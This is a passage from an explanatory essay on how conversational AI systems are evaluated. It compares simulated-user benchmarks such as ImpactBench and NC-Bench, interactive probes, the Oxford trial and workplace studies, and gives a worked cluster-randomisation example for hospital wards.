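The two tests also measured different things. Ibrahim and colleagues counted things the chatbot did, so the simulated user only had to give it opportunities to do them. The Oxford trial measured the participants' own decisions. A simulated user that is a little too articulate may still prompt a chatbot to claim that it had a childhood, but such a user is a poor guide to which symptoms a worried person will forget to mention, or which of three suggestions she will believe.

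*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models to score whether the models' conduct was likely to be good for people. Models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did especially badly at supporting users' own learning. When experts reviewed a sample, most of them agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases. This is useful evidence about how chatbots behave, but the experts checked the judge's verdicts, not whether anyone had learned less. Measuring the impact on humans that the benchmark is named for would require testing people.

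### Turning conversation analysis into a benchmark

Testers can check whether a model makes the right kind of move at one point in a conversation, instead of scoring the whole conversation. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) does this with 14 patterns from conversation analysis and at least 20 examples of each. The model being tested receives a short conversation and writes the next line. A second model classifies the line by the action it performs, such as answering or acknowledging, and a rule specifies which actions are acceptable. If the user says "Got it" after an explanation, "Glad to help" passes and a further explanation fails.

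The researchers tested six small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models almost always answered a plain question when they were supposed to, but had more trouble when they were supposed to say less. When asked to repeat what they had just said, they did so in only 21.2% of cases, and most of the failures were paraphrases. After a closing remark such as "Got it", they passed 75.2% of the time, and when they failed, it was usually because they kept explaining.

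Models also did worse on requests that required them to collect several details from the user. Scores on this complex set ranged from 62% to 78%, compared with 75% to 91% on the basic set. Qwen-3B tied for first on the basic set but came last on the complex one. Claude Haiku 4.5 led on neither, so conversational skill doesn't simply grow with a model's size or general ability. However, the test included none of the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

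The repeat requests show how hard it is to decide the right answer in advance. On a bad phone line, "What did you say?" usually calls for a repetition. In a typed chat, the words are still on the screen, so a user who asks this may want an explanation or may be offended. The meaning depends on the occasion, as Garfinkel said it always does, but the scoring rule counts only a full or partial repetition as correct.

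A checklist like this removes interaction again, because nobody replies to the model's line as Ines replied to Colin's offer. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with a human annotator's, but neither the judge nor the annotator took part in the conversation. The examples also came from written scenarios and existing datasets rather than recordings of natural talk.

Moore and colleagues call the benchmark a controlled diagnostic and warn that training a model directly on its patterns could raise the score without improving real conversation. As a diagnostic, it is more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A chatbot that keeps lecturing after "Got it" has a fault that users will notice, but stopping there doesn't show that it can handle the rest of a conversation.

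Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse proposed a less rigid method in *Interactive probes* (2024). A tester makes a move that calls for a continuation, such as starting a story or signalling trouble understanding, and then examines the turns that follow. This allows for more than one good response and lets the system recover after a bad one. *Interactive probes* sketches the first probes for storytelling and repair, not a finished benchmark. Human testers will also react to the system a little differently each time, which makes the results harder to compare.

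### Testing AI where people work

None of these methods restores much of the normative or relational part of an activity. The Oxford participants were strangers to the chatbot, and no one would have to explain a wrong answer to a participant's family. A simulated customer can express disappointment but can't take its business elsewhere. To study obligations and continuing relationships, researchers have to work in settings where people already have them.

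Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue for more research of this kind. They distinguish an AI system's immediate output from what happens after people start using it. A benchmark can establish how often a summary is accurate, but finding out whether summaries improve anyone's work requires studying the people who use them. The paper recommends first having those people help define the problem and the desired change, then testing the system in regular use. This position paper does not include a trial of the approach. In 2026, Angela Aristidou of University College London similarly proposed that evaluators study AI within the teams that use it.

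The table compares four ways of testing.

| Test | Who is on the other side | Can testers repeat it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC-Bench | Nobody after the model's line | Yes, with the same examples | Whether a model makes a suitable next move |
| τ-bench | A simulated user | Yes, though the wording varies | Whether an agent can complete a task for a cooperative customer |
| Oxford trial | Recruited people with invented problems | Yes, with new participants | What people decide after using a model |
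| Workplace study | Staff and the people they serve | Only roughly, because the workplace changes | Who takes on extra work, and who answers for mistakes |

Testing with people can cost less than this ranking might suggest. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the researchers also had to pay for replacements, the recruitment platform and their own time. The delay was a bigger problem, because developers had replaced the models by the time the study was published, sixteen months after the last conversation. A company testing its own product could have had the main result within weeks.

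Workplace studies take longer and are harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI that drafts care plans is worth having. An observer who spent three months on a ward could find out who corrects the drafts, whether the night nurse relies on them, and whether anyone still asks patients what they want. But if patients did better, the cause might be a new head nurse rather than the AI. The hospital could deal with this by assigning the AI to some wards at random, as Moyle and colleagues did with the robotic seal in care homes.

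Random assignment by ward requires a lot of wards, because people on the same ward tend to have similar results. If there are N people in groups of m, they provide only as much information as a smaller number of unrelated people:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how alike results are within a group. It is 0 when members' results are no more alike than strangers' and 1 when they are identical. With 20 wards of 20 nurses and a ρ of 0.05, the 400 nurses provide about as much information as 205 independent nurses. If ρ is 0.3, they provide about as much as 60. Nurses who share work, advice and habits are likely to have similar results, so studying their cooperation requires a larger and more expensive study.

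The hospital may also replace the model before the study ends, which would make a count of the old model's errors much less useful. But a finding that nobody had time to check the drafts at night would probably still apply, because the new model's drafts would go to the same night nurse.
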